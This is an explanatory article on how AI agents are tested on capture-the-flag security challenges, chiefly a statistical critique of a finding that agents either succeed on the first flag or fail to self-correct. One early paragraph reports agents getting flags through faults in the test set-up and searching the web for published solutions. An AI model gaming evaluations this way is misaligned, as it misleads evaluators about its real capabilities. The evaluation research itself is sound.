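# First-Try Success and Failure to Self-Correct in AI Agents on Security Challenges

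## Security challenges, AI agents and what counts as an attempt

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle whose answer is a hidden string of text, the flag. The organisers plant a weakness in a program, website or file, and anyone who finds and exploits it can read the flag and submit it for points. Hackers have competed in CTFs since the 1990s, and universities, companies and military academies also use them for teaching. In the common "jeopardy" format, each challenge stands alone and has one fixed answer, while in the attack-defence format, teams defend their own servers and attack their rivals'. The usual AI benchmarks take their puzzles from jeopardy contests.

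Researchers now set these puzzles to AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, issuing commands to a computer and reading the output. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that in 83 of 90 successes, the agent solved the challenge with the first flag it submitted, although the rules allowed three. The laboratory tentatively inferred from this that agents either succeed on the first attempt or fail to correct themselves. That conclusion depends on what "attempt" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different things.

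### What a challenge measures

Competitions commonly sort their challenges into six categories, and *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) includes all six in the 40-task benchmark that the 2025 result is based on. In cryptography, the largest category (16 tasks), the player recovers a message or a key by exploiting a flaw in how someone implemented a cipher. Web security (8) concerns flaws in web applications. In reverse engineering (6), the player works out what a compiled program does. In forensics (4), the player extracts hidden or deleted information from files, memory dumps or recorded network traffic. In exploitation (2), which competitors call "pwn", the player makes a vulnerable system run the player's own code or grant extra privileges. The remaining 4 tasks are classed as miscellaneous.

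Evaluators like these puzzles because a program can grade an answer by comparing two strings, and because human teams have already tried the same challenges in competition, which provides a baseline. Zhang and colleagues argue that well-chosen challenges are also a fair stand-in for real hacking, partly because some involve vulnerabilities from actual software. They concede that a typical challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion may chain several discoveries. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that CTFs also test only offence, so they don't measure any help the same models give defenders.

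A correct flag proves that an agent has the string, but not that it solved the challenge. Zhang and colleagues found agents getting flags through faults in the test set-up, such as data left over in a cache, and had to fix those faults. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, told an agent to submit flags for an easier, high-school-level set without solving the tasks, and it still got nine right. The agent needed only a turn or two for seven of them, so the tasks may simply have been easy, but the experiment did not settle whether the model had seen some answers in training. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, several times found models searching the web for published solutions.

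### Cybench and first solve time

The Cybench tasks come from four competitions: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert. All four set professional-level problems, whereas earlier benchmarks used contests for school and university students. Each task has a written description, often little more than an instruction to capture the flag on a given server, along with starter files and an evaluator that checks the answer. The agent works in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, and can reach the target server only over the network. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solution script for every task and ran it automatically to make sure that no agent failed because a task was unsolvable. To give partial credit, they broke the tasks into subtasks, which are smaller questions that lead up to the flag.

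The benchmark measures a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes across the 40 tasks and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. First solve time is useful because it is based on how competitors performed, while the points assigned to a challenge often reflect how hard the organisers expected it to be.

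These first-solve times are rougher than they look, though. SekaiCTF and Glacier announced first solves automatically in a public chat channel. HackTheBox did not, so Zhang and colleagues used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved everything, which would miss a quicker solve by any other team. For one HKCert task, they knew only that four teams had solved it by 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. They recorded 52 minutes, assuming that the task, which the organisers had labelled easy, was released with a second wave of challenges at the four-hour mark. Peters accepts more generally that first-solve times reflect the fastest group rather than a typical expert, and that teams may work on several challenges in parallel or in sequence. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, instead estimates how long an expert would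 need for each of its narrow cyber tasks. This avoids the race between teams but relies on someone's judgement.

Even if first solve time is a rough measure, it marked a clear limit for the models of 2024. Without subtasks to guide them, none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the benchmark in a single run per task. Newer models score much higher. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports 94.1% for GPT-5.5 on 39 tasks. (It used the Inspect Evals version of *Cybench*, which dropped one task in March 2026 over a software licence, so newer papers report 39 tasks and older ones 40.) *CT0* (2026) shows scores on a subset of 33 challenges rising from under 20% to above 80% over two years of model releases, and concludes that solving whole challenges no longer separates the strongest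 models. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), agents still struggle with problems such as novel mathematical cryptography, custom logic and race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the exact timing of events.

### The agent loop

An agent starts with the task description and the list of files. The model reasons about these and picks an action, normally a terminal command. The scaffold, the software around the model, runs the command and returns the output, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The model reads the output and picks its next action, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits a flag or hits a limit. One action and its output make up a turn.

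Zhang and colleagues write the turn as three operations:

- Act: rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ). From its memory m the model produces a response r, which contains an action a.
- Execute: sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The action changes the state s of the environment, which returns an observation o.
- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The scaffold adds the response and the observation to the memory.

Whatever an agent learns from a mistake can reach its later decisions only through m or through files it has left in the environment. In the original Cybench agent, the memory passed to the model held the opening prompt and the last three turns, so an error message from five turns back was lost unless the model had carried it forward in its notes. The response format encouraged such notes by having the model write a reflection on the last output, a plan, a thought about the next step and a log of past commands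 before giving its action. Shanghai AI Lab used a similar loop, known as ReAct (for reasoning and acting), with a memory module that stored the history of the run.

Scaffolds differ in what happens when the agent submits an answer. In the original Cybench agent, the first answer ends the task, right or wrong, so no agent could succeed on a second submission. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, gives the model a submit tool. Its standard agent allows one submission by default, according to the institute's *ReAct Agent* documentation. If the evaluator raises the limit, an agent that submits a wrong answer can try again in the same run. Shanghai AI Lab ran its challenges in Inspect with a limit of three, which was also the default in the June 2025 version of Inspect Evals' *Cybench*.

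### Four meanings of "attempt"

The smallest unit that people call an attempt is a single terminal command. Turtayev and colleagues use the word this way in a caption about an agent that makes "several attempts" with one file-listing tool before it finds what it needs.

A line of attack is a larger unit: one hypothesis about how to solve the challenge, which the agent pursues over several turns. A scaffold can count commands automatically, but someone has to read the log and judge where one line of attack stops and another begins.

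A submission is one answer handed in for grading. A run is one complete try at the challenge, from a clean start until the agent succeeds or reaches a limit. It may include many commands, several approaches and, if the rules allow, more than one submission. Except in that caption, Turtayev and colleagues use "attempt" to mean a run. They reset both the agent and its environment between runs, so nothing the agent learned in one run carries over to the next.

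| Work | What "attempt" refers to | Number per challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | run | one, or the best of three |
| Turtayev and colleagues | run (a command in one caption) | up to ten |
| Shanghai AI Lab, CTF experiment | submission | up to three in a single run |
| Shanghai AI Lab, autonomous-attack experiment | run | up to five |
| Kassianik and colleagues | submission | up to three in each of three runs |
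| *CT0* | run | three, each of up to 300 interactions |

Two experiments in the same Shanghai report use "attempt" in different senses. Scoring also differs. *CT0* counts a challenge as solved if any of the three runs succeeds (pass@3), whereas Kassianik and colleagues average over their three runs, in which an agent may submit up to nine answers in total. The phrase "three attempts" alone therefore doesn't show which meaning or scoring method applies.

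The same ambiguity has caused a bug in benchmark code. The changelog of Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, another set of CTF tasks, records a fix from May 2026. The code had passed each challenge's turn limit to the "attempts" setting, which limits how many answers an agent can submit. As a result, an agent could submit as many answers as it was supposed to have turns.

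### A toy run

Suppose a puzzle has two files. One contains ten numbers, 105 111 100 106 123 115 111 120 112 125, and the other contains a short poem, which is a decoy. The description asks for a flag in the form flag{...}. To produce the numbers, the puzzle's maker moved each letter of the flag three places forward in the alphabet, then replaced every character with its ASCII code.

The agent's first command prints both files. The agent guesses that each number points to a letter in the poem, and writes a script to pick those letters out. The script crashes because of a misspelt file name. The agent corrects the name, runs the script again and gets ten letters that spell nothing. It then drops the poem and reads the numbers as character codes, which gives iodj{soxp}, with the braces where a flag would have them. Since "iodj" is "flag" with each letter moved three places forward in the alphabet,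 the agent shifts the letters back and gets flag{plum}, which it submits and the grader accepts.

The agent succeeded on its first try if we count submissions or runs, since it solved the challenge in its first run with the only answer it submitted. It did not if we count lines of attack, since the poem didn't lead to the answer and the agent needed a second idea. It also did not if we count commands, since it issued five before submitting, including one that crashed and one that ran without errors but printed nonsense.

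Correcting the file name is a *repair* because the agent fixes a faulty step and keeps its line of attack. Switching from the poem to the character codes is a *change of strategy* because the agent drops one line of attack for another. *Recovery* means reaching the solution after an error within the same run, through repair, a change of strategy or both. A repair can work but achieve little. Here it produced a working script based on a wrong idea, and the agent would have failed if it had kept refining that script.

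Lines of attack are not always easy to separate. When the agent undoes the letter shift, one reader of the log may see this as the next step of the character-code idea, while another may see it as a new hypothesis. Anyone who wants to count lines of attack has to choose a rule for such cases beforehand.

The agent could instead submit iodj{soxp} as soon as it sees it, learn from the grader that it is wrong, and only then notice the shift and submit flag{plum}. The reasoning would be almost the same, but the run would be a second-submission success, or a failure under the original Cybench rule of one answer. The number of submissions therefore depends partly on how much an agent checks before submitting, which is separate from its ability to correct a mistake.

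Something similar happened in the challenge *It Has Begun*, whose flag comes in fragments. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent recognised, in its written reflection on the last output, that a decoded string was only part of the flag. It kept looking and solved the challenge. In three runs without the reflection and planning fields, the agent submitted a single fragment as the whole answer, and each run ended there. Four runs are too few to prove that the reflection made the difference. But a count of submissions would record the successful run as a first-try success and leave out the check that came before it.

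## The 2025 finding and what it shows

Shanghai AI Lab ran its CTF experiment as part of a broad survey of AI risks, which also covered areas such as biological hazards, persuasion and self-replication. It used the challenges to estimate "uplift", meaning how much an agent would help a moderately skilled attacker who works alongside it. A separate experiment tested agents acting alone. The claim about self-correction came from a closer look at the successful CTF runs, and the laboratory does not appear to have designed those runs to test it.

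### How the laboratory ran the challenges

The laboratory tested 18 language models that were available by 10 July 2025, ranging from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It tested three of them (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) both with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of 21 configurations.

Each configuration was run on all 40 Cybench tasks in Inspect. The agent worked in a Kali Linux sandbox, an isolated environment with a command line, a Python interpreter and a function for submitting flags. It could install any software and had unrestricted internet access. The system prompt described the model as a skilled cybersecurity professional and a top CTF player.

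The laboratory used minimal prompts for all the tasks because it wanted to know what agents could do without hints. The minimal prompt for the challenge *Avatar* contains the name of one file, a server address and a request for the flag. An easier version adds that the server accepts only certain inputs and that the solution is to work around this restriction. The Inspect Evals edition of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark still used the minimal prompts by default in June 2026.

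Every configuration got one run per task, with up to three submissions and 30 messages. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, part of the Inspect documentation, explains that a message limit covers every message in a conversation. A normal turn adds two messages, one with the model's command and one with the output. Thirty messages therefore allow about 15 turns, which the laboratory calls rounds, though the opening prompts also count toward the limit. (The laboratory's text mentions 30 turns at one point, but the caption of its results chart gives 15 rounds, which fits how Inspect counts.) Submitting a flag also takes a turn. When a run reaches the limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as a failure.

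The June 2025 Inspect Evals edition of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also had a default limit of 30 messages, and its instructions used 75 as an example of how to raise it. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* gives the original benchmark's limit as 15 steps for agents working without subtasks, so the laboratory's choice of 30 messages at least made its scores easier to compare with older ones. Elsewhere in the same survey, the laboratory allowed 75 messages on general tests of agents' abilities and up to 150 steps in the autonomous-attack experiment.

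### Ninety solves in 840 runs

Shanghai AI Lab gives each configuration's score as a percentage of the 40 tasks, so one solved task is worth 2.5 points. Converting the percentages back into tasks gives these totals:

| Tasks solved (of 40) | Configurations | Solves in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 |
| 9 | o4-mini; Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning; Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning | 27 |
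| 8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning; Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 |
| 7 | GPT-4o; Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 14 |
| 4 | DeepSeek-V3; QwQ-32B | 8 |
| 3 | Llama 3.3 70B; Qwen2.5-72B | 6 |
| 2 | Mistral Small 3.1; Qwen3-8B with reasoning; Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 6 |
| 1 | Llama 3.1 70B; Llama 3.1 405B; Qwen2.5-32B | 3 |
| 0 | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen2.5-7B; Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 0 |

The 21 configurations made 840 runs and solved the challenge in 90 of them, or 10.7%. The best configuration, DeepSeek-R1, solved only a quarter of the tasks. The top eight configurations account for 67 of the 90 solves.

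All the successes also came from just eleven challenges, according to the laboratory's chart of solves per challenge, and 15 configurations solved each of the two most popular. No model solved any of the other 29 under these limits, and those challenges accounted for 609 of the 840 runs. Most of the solved challenges had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes. The laboratory points to two exceptions, *Permuted* (42 minutes) and *Unbreakable* (132 minutes), and suggests that the strongest models may have been starting to solve challenges that take people longer.

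Knowing about security was not enough to solve the challenges. The three configurations that solved none still scored between 83% and 87% on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge. Written reasoning seems to have helped more. With it, Qwen3-32B went from two solves to seven and Qwen3-8B from none to two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from eight to nine, but a single lucky run could produce a difference that small.

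Of the 90 solves, 83 came with the first flag the agent submitted and 7 with the second or third.

### Two kinds of failure

The laboratory sorts the 750 failed runs by the limit that ended them. Some agents ran out of rounds. The laboratory describes their style as "cautious yet disoriented", meaning that they explore and try several strategies but lack the reasoning ability or knowledge to find a solution in time. It considers this typical of weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini also ran out of rounds on tasks that were too hard for them.

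Other agents used all three submissions, a style the laboratory calls "confident yet flawed". These agents can follow a plan to a plausible answer, but they miss a detail and don't check the result properly. The laboratory's main examples are Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, which it describes as having mid-to-high capability, although together they solved only four tasks on this benchmark.

The laboratory infers from the 83 first-submission successes that agents behave with "high determinism" and don't work by trial and error. When a model can find the right path, it tends to follow it precisely and get the flag on the first try. When the first flag is wrong, later ones rarely succeed, and the laboratory takes this to suggest that models generally lack the ability to reflect on their work and correct it. It adds that models tend to respond to a wrong flag by either abandoning their approach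 entirely or repeating the same flawed process.

This last observation would be more direct evidence than a count of submissions, but the laboratory does not report how often either thing happened. Abandoning an approach is also not necessarily a failure to correct, since changing strategy may be the only way to reach the flag.

### The restatement of February 2026

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab wrote that the pattern "appears to imply" a lack of self-correction. In version 1.5 of its survey, from February 2026, the lab cut its account of the CTF experiment to one paragraph and dropped the hedge, describing "a critical lack of iterative self-correction". It wrote that agents typically display "first-try success" but fail to debug or change strategy when they run into errors.

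The summary in version 1.5 appears to rest on the same 840 runs as the first finding, so it does not seem to confirm that finding independently. Version 1.5 covers newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but reports no CTF scores for them. Its new results on cyber offence come from PACEbench, the autonomous-attack benchmark, and its change log lists no update to the CTF experiment.

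The claim also broadened, from what happens after an agent submits a wrong flag in July to errors in general in February, including whether agents can debug, which a count of submissions doesn't measure. The summary presents the result as a limit on "autonomous reliability", although the laboratory had used CTFs to estimate how much an agent would help a human attacker, who can step in when a run goes wrong. The statement that agents fail to change strategy is also hard to reconcile with the laboratory's earlier description of agents that ran out of rounds while trying several strategies.

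### The missing denominator

The claim that later submissions rarely succeed is about runs in which the first flag was wrong. Checking it requires the number of such runs, W, which Shanghai AI Lab does not report. The late success rate, meaning the chance that an agent solves the challenge with its second or third flag after a wrong first one, is 7/W. The published figure of 83 out of 90 is the share of successful runs that needed only one submission, so it leaves out every run that failed.

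The table below shows how much depends on W. The first two values are only illustrations. The third is the maximum, which W reaches if every agent that didn't succeed with its first flag submitted a wrong one.

| W | First flag correct | Solved later, after a wrong first flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83 of 133 (62%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| 200 | 83 of 283 (29%) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| 757 | 83 of 840 (9.9%) | 7 of 757 (0.9%) |

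All three rows are compatible with 83 of 90. In the first, agents recovered in one of every seven runs with a wrong flag, which is too often to call a general inability to recover. In the second, they recovered in about one in 29, so it would be fair to say they rarely recovered. The maximum of 757 is probably far too high, since it assumes that even the most disoriented agents submitted something.

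In the laboratory's colour-coded chart of all 840 runs, orange cells mark the runs that used up three submissions. Adding the seven late solves to the number of orange cells gives a minimum for W. The exact number can't be worked out from the chart, because red cells include both agents that submitted one or two wrong flags before running out of rounds and agents that submitted nothing. The laboratory could presumably count it from its logs.

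Seven successes are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If W were 50, a standard 95% confidence interval for the late success rate would run from about 7% to 26%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation assumes the runs are independent, but related models worked on the same tasks.

How to interpret the late success rate also depends on which agents submitted the wrong flags. If most of the wrong flags came from models like Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, the rate would mainly describe agents that solved very little. It would be much weaker evidence about DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini, but the laboratory draws its conclusion about agents in general.

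### Corrections before the first submission

Even an exact late success rate would cover only the errors that ended up in a submitted flag. An agent can make and correct many others before submitting. The agent in the toy puzzle did so twice and still counted as a first-submission success. The laboratory's agents could do the same, since they also saw the result of every command.

Agents are particularly likely to correct mistakes before submitting when the answer is a flag. Flags often have a fixed format, so an agent that has gone wrong can often tell that its string is not the answer. An agent that made a serious mistake in every run but always fixed it before submitting would have all its successes on the first submission. So would an agent that solved easy tasks without error and gave up at the first error on anything harder. The laboratory's measure would be the same for both, although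 only the first agent corrects its mistakes. A high share of first-submission successes is therefore weak evidence that agents fail to self-correct.

Reasoning models may do some of their correction within a single turn, because they can consider an idea and reject it in their written reasoning before issuing any command. This may partly explain why reasoning helped the two Qwen3 models, although the scores alone aren't enough to establish this.

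Some of the 83 may also be cases where the agent remembered the flag from its training data or found a published solution online. Both were possible because the tasks come from public competitions and the sandbox had open internet access. Peters has caught models searching for solutions in similar tests. Nothing indicates that this happened often here, but a count of submissions would not reveal it.

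### Fifteen rounds and one run

The limit on turns makes late successes harder. Suppose an agent spends three turns reading the files, six writing and debugging a script, and one submitting the result. If the flag is wrong, it has about five turns left to find the mistake, fix it and submit again. If it submits its first flag in turn 14, it has almost no chance of recovering from a wrong answer, however good it is at correcting itself. UK AISI recommends multiple submissions where someone would naturally try again after feedback, such as an engineer fixing a bug with the help of tests, but that only works if the agent has enough turns left to use the feedback. An agent that used all three submissions within the laboratory's limit had, on average, at most five turns for each.

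The same problem affects the runs that ended without a flag. The laboratory attributes these to fundamental limits in reasoning or knowledge. This may well be right for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the cause is unclear for the stronger models, because a run that stops after 15 rounds can't show whether the agent was unable to solve the challenge or just needed more rounds. Cybench scores have since risen far above 25%, though newer models and longer runs both contributed.

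The inference about determinism has a simpler flaw. A deterministic agent would do much the same thing if it tried the same task again, but the laboratory ran each configuration only once per task. An agent that has an even chance of solving each of ten tasks, and submits only flags it has checked, would solve about five in a single pass, all on the first submission. Another agent that always solves the same five tasks and never the rest would produce the same record. Only a second pass could distinguish them, because the first agent would then probably solve a different set of tasks.

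The laboratory seems to have known that runs vary. In its autonomous-attack experiment, it allowed up to five runs per task. To encourage different strategies, it set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to 0.7.

### What survives

The extra submissions hardly changed the scores. If the laboratory had stopped every run after the first submitted flag, as with the original Cybench agent, and the agents had submitted the same flags, the overall success rate would have been 9.9% instead of 10.7%. Readers comparing these scores with older ones can largely ignore the difference in submission rules, at least for models of this generation.

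In each of the seven late solves, an agent submitted a wrong flag and later found the right one, so it isn't strictly true that agents succeed immediately or not at all. The laboratory doesn't describe these runs, so the agents could have done anything from correcting a typing error to trying a completely new approach.

The laboratory's view also has some support, which doesn't depend on the exact value of W. First flags were correct in 83 out of 83 + W runs, and later flags in 7 out of W. The later rate is lower if W is at least 8, which it must be, because seven agents recovered from a wrong first flag and some others submitted three wrong flags. In the table above, the success rate for first flags is between four and eleven times the rate for later flags. So an agent that had just submitted a wrong flag was less likely to solve the challenge than an agent submitting for the first time.

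A failure to self-correct would produce this gap, but so would wrong first flags that came mostly on harder tasks or left too few turns for another try. To find out whether the agents were bad at recovering, one would need to know how often a fresh run would solve the same tasks in the number of turns the agents had left.

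## Compare continuing with starting again

An agent whose ability never changes will still tend to do worse on second tries than on first tries, because it retries only the tasks it failed, and those are mostly the hard ones. A low success rate after a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about self-correction unless there is a baseline to compare it with.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent gets up to three tries at each of 40 tasks and stops when it succeeds. Ten of the tasks are easy, with a 95% chance of success per try, and the other 30 are hard, with a 0.5% chance. The tries are independent because the agent forgets everything between them, so it neither learns from a failure nor gets stuck because of one.

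On the first try, the agent solves an average of 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 easy tasks and 30 × 0.005 = 0.15 hard ones. That leaves 0.5 easy tasks and 29.85 hard ones for the second try, which adds 0.5 × 0.95 + 29.85 × 0.005 = 0.62 solves. The third try works the same way.

| Try | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Expected solves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30 | 9.65 | 24.1% |
| Second | 0.5 | 29.85 | 0.62 | 2.1% |
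| Third | 0.025 | 29.70 | 0.17 | 0.6% |

About 92% of the solves (9.65 of 10.45) come on the first try, the same share as Shanghai AI Lab's 83 of 90. The success rate falls more than tenfold from the first try to the second only because the mix of tasks changes. Easy tasks make up 25% of first tries but less than 2% of second tries, while the agent stays the same.

The numbers are invented, so the match isn't evidence of how the laboratory's agents worked. But it does show that an agent with no failure of self-correction could have produced a figure like 83 of 90.

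The size of the drop depends on how much difficulty varies. Let p be the chance of solving a given task in one try, with mean μ and variance σ² across tasks. A task reaches the second try with probability 1 − p, and the agent then solves it with probability p. The success rate on second tries is therefore the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p, which works out as:

second-try rate = μ − σ²/(1 − μ)

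If all tasks are equally hard, σ² is zero and there is no drop. An agent with a 24.1% chance on each of the 40 tasks would also succeed on 24.1% of its second tries, and only 43% of its solves would come on the first try.

### How uneven real tasks are

Real benchmarks are closer to the example than one might expect. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software tasks. It solved 77 tasks all eight times and never solved 28. Its overall success rate was 68%. If the tasks had been equally hard, it should have solved only about seven of them all eight times, and it would almost certainly have solved every task at least once.

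A much larger set of runs shows a similar pattern. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents across four combinations of model and scaffold. They used the intraclass correlation, ρ, to measure how strongly results cluster by task. A ρ of 0 means that two runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and a ρ of 1 means that all runs on a task end the same way. They found values between 0.71 and 0.82.

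For success-or-failure results, ρ is σ²/(μ(1 − μ)), and the formula above becomes μ(1 − ρ). With ρ in this range, an independent run on a task that the agent has just failed would succeed about 18% to 29% as often as an ordinary run. Clustering that strong would alone explain the lower end of the four- to elevenfold gap between first and later flags in the Shanghai data. The laboratory also pooled agents of very different strength, which makes the chances of success vary even more.

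An older CTF experiment shows the drop in fresh runs, where a failure to self-correct can't be the cause. In 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research noticed that an agent could solve a task from InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges, in one run and fail it in the next with identical settings. They therefore allowed up to ten runs per task instead of one, each from a clean start. With a limit of ten turns per run, GPT-4 went from solving 40 of 85 tasks to 53, and GPT-4o from 26 to 43.

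If the single run was the first of the ten and the agent stopped at its first success, these totals also give the success rate of the later runs. GPT-4o solved 17 more tasks in 395 to 531 further runs, a success rate of 3% to 4%, compared with 31% for first runs. GPT-4's rate fell from 47% to the same 3% to 4%. The agents had no memory of their failures, so they could not have carried a wrong idea over from an earlier run. Most of the remaining tasks were too hard for them to solve in ten turns.

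Repeated runs can also raise a score a good deal even when each later run rarely succeeds. Turtayev and colleagues' final agent, with a better scaffold and up to five runs of 30 turns, solved 81 of the 85 tasks.

### The restart baseline

The comparison has to stay within one task so that differences in difficulty aren't mistaken for differences in the ability to recover. Suppose an agent has a budget of B turns and submits a wrong flag at turn t, leaving B − t turns. An experimenter can let it continue, or wipe its memory, restore the environment and give a fresh run the same B − t turns. The success rate of such fresh runs is the *restart baseline*.

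Shen and colleagues write the two quantities as V(hₜ), the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history h at step t, and R(x, B − t), the chance that a fresh run solves task x in the remaining steps. The difference between them falls into one of three cases.

**Continuing is better.** The failed work was worth keeping. The agent may have learned from its mistake, or it may only have benefited from earlier work such as reading the files and installing tools. A stricter test gives the fresh run the whole budget B instead of the remainder. If continuing still does better, that earlier work doesn't fully explain the advantage.

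**The two rates are equal.** The history doesn't help the agent learn from its error, but it doesn't keep the agent stuck either, as in the worked example. The rates can also be equal because both are close to zero, in which case the task is too hard to show anything about recovery.

**If continuing is worse than starting again**, the earlier attempt is hurting the agent's performance. The agent may be committed to a wrong idea or have damaged its environment, or the failed work may be taking up too much of its memory. This result would be evidence for the kind of failure the laboratory described.

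Imagine 20 runs of 30 turns each on one challenge. In ten of them the agent submits a wrong flag at turn 15, and two of those ten runs later succeed. A recovery rate of 20% sounds poor. But if only one of the 20 runs found the flag within its first 15 turns, the restart baseline is about 5%, and continuing seems to have helped. If eight of them did, the baseline is 40%, and the agent would probably have done better to start again. (With so few runs, neither conclusion would be secure.)

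Ordinary logs can supply both numbers if there are enough runs per task. The share of all runs that succeed within b turns estimates a fresh run's chance of success with a budget of b turns. Shanghai AI Lab ran each agent only once per challenge, so its data can't provide this baseline for any particular agent and challenge.

A more direct method is to save the state of a run and continue from it many times. That requires an exact copy of the environment, which is not always possible. Shen and colleagues reconstructed 70 of the 94 runs they tried to replay, and the others failed because the programs printed different values each time.

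### What the comparison has shown so far

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, use two simple cases to prove that neither continuing nor starting again is always best. Both cases can be illustrated with a puzzle that has a 20-turn limit. In the first, every run finds the flag at turn 12, so an agent still working at turn 10 needs only two more turns, while a fresh run would need twelve and has only ten. In the second, a run either spots the trick in its first three turns or never does, so an agent still working at turn 10 has no chance, while a fresh run has a good one. Someone who knew only that the agent had not yet succeeded could not tell which case applied.

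In their experiments, the effect of restarting depended heavily on the model. They gave two models five runs each on seven software tasks, with 30 model calls per run, and used the logs to calculate what would have happened if every unfinished run had restarted after call 16. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which usually finished early, success would have risen from 82.9% to 85.1%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed more than 16 calls, it would have fallen from 68.6% to 26.3%. Luna's gain came entirely from one failed run and did not reappear on 12 new tasks.

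The largest comparison favours continuing. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated restarts by stopping a recorded run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another run on the same task, which could use only what was left of a shared token budget. They tried 224 combinations of agent, budget and rule for choosing which runs to stop. Continuing the original run solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of them, and seven of the other eight were ties. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, for example, one agent solved 28.7% of tasks when it continued and 20.7% when a trained predictor picked half of the runs to restart.

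Continuing seems to have helped more by saving work than through self-correction. A fresh run had to explore the code again and often ran out of tokens. When the two runs didn't share a budget, replacing a run left the chance of solving the task about the same. The comparison also included every run still going at 20,000 tokens, whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) used the stricter test on mathematics problems, giving the fresh run as many tokens as the original reasoning and its continuation combined. Continuing did better in all nine exactly matched comparisons. However, these nine came from a group that Bulut chose because the model usually succeeded when it continued the original reasoning, so they provide little evidence about reasoning that has gone wrong. In most of the group, a fresh run with a large enough token budget did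 as well as continuing, so the earlier reasoning mainly saved tokens.

Continuing can also be worse than starting again. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents with temporary faults, such as a tool returning an error, then either let them resume with a notice about the error or restarted them. When the fault came early, resumed runs succeeded less often than restarted ones in all three model families tested. With a late tool error, their main model completed 28 of 30 tasks after restarting and 24 after resuming, a gap that could easily be chance. They had chosen tasks that the model reliably solves, so a fresh run was almost sure to succeed. The restarted runs could also use more computation, and the agents had not caused the errors themselves.

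Shen and colleagues come closest to addressing the question about recovery, because they studied runs in which the agent had gone wrong. They took 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved between two and six times out of eight, and continued each run from many steps. Every run reached a point after which the agent's chance of success stayed very low, with an upper confidence bound below 15%. Restarting at the best measured point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. But finding that point took an average of 331 continuations per run. Restarting where a judge model had located the first mistake did not help.

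These results are compatible with Srinivasan and colleagues' because the studies looked at different kinds of runs. An average unfinished run is worth continuing, but some runs will fail even if continued, and it is hard to tell which during the run. Continuing after a wrong submission is probably less worthwhile than continuing an average unfinished run, but more worthwhile than continuing one that can't recover. None of the five studies used CTF challenges, so results on those could differ.

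### pass@k and how many runs it needs

The usual measure of what fresh runs can achieve is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent runs solves a task. If a single run succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run each task n times, count the successes c and ask how often k runs drawn at random from the n would include a success. The standard estimator is:

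pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent solves a task in 2 of 10 runs and we want pass@3. Of the 120 ways to choose three runs, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give 49%, and that shortcut underestimates pass@3 on average.

The formula has to be applied to each task before averaging. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that applying it to a pooled success rate generally gives a different quantity. In the worked example, the true average pass@3 is 26%, but the pooled rate of 24.1% would give 56%, because that calculation uses the same moderate success rate for every task when most are nearly impossible.

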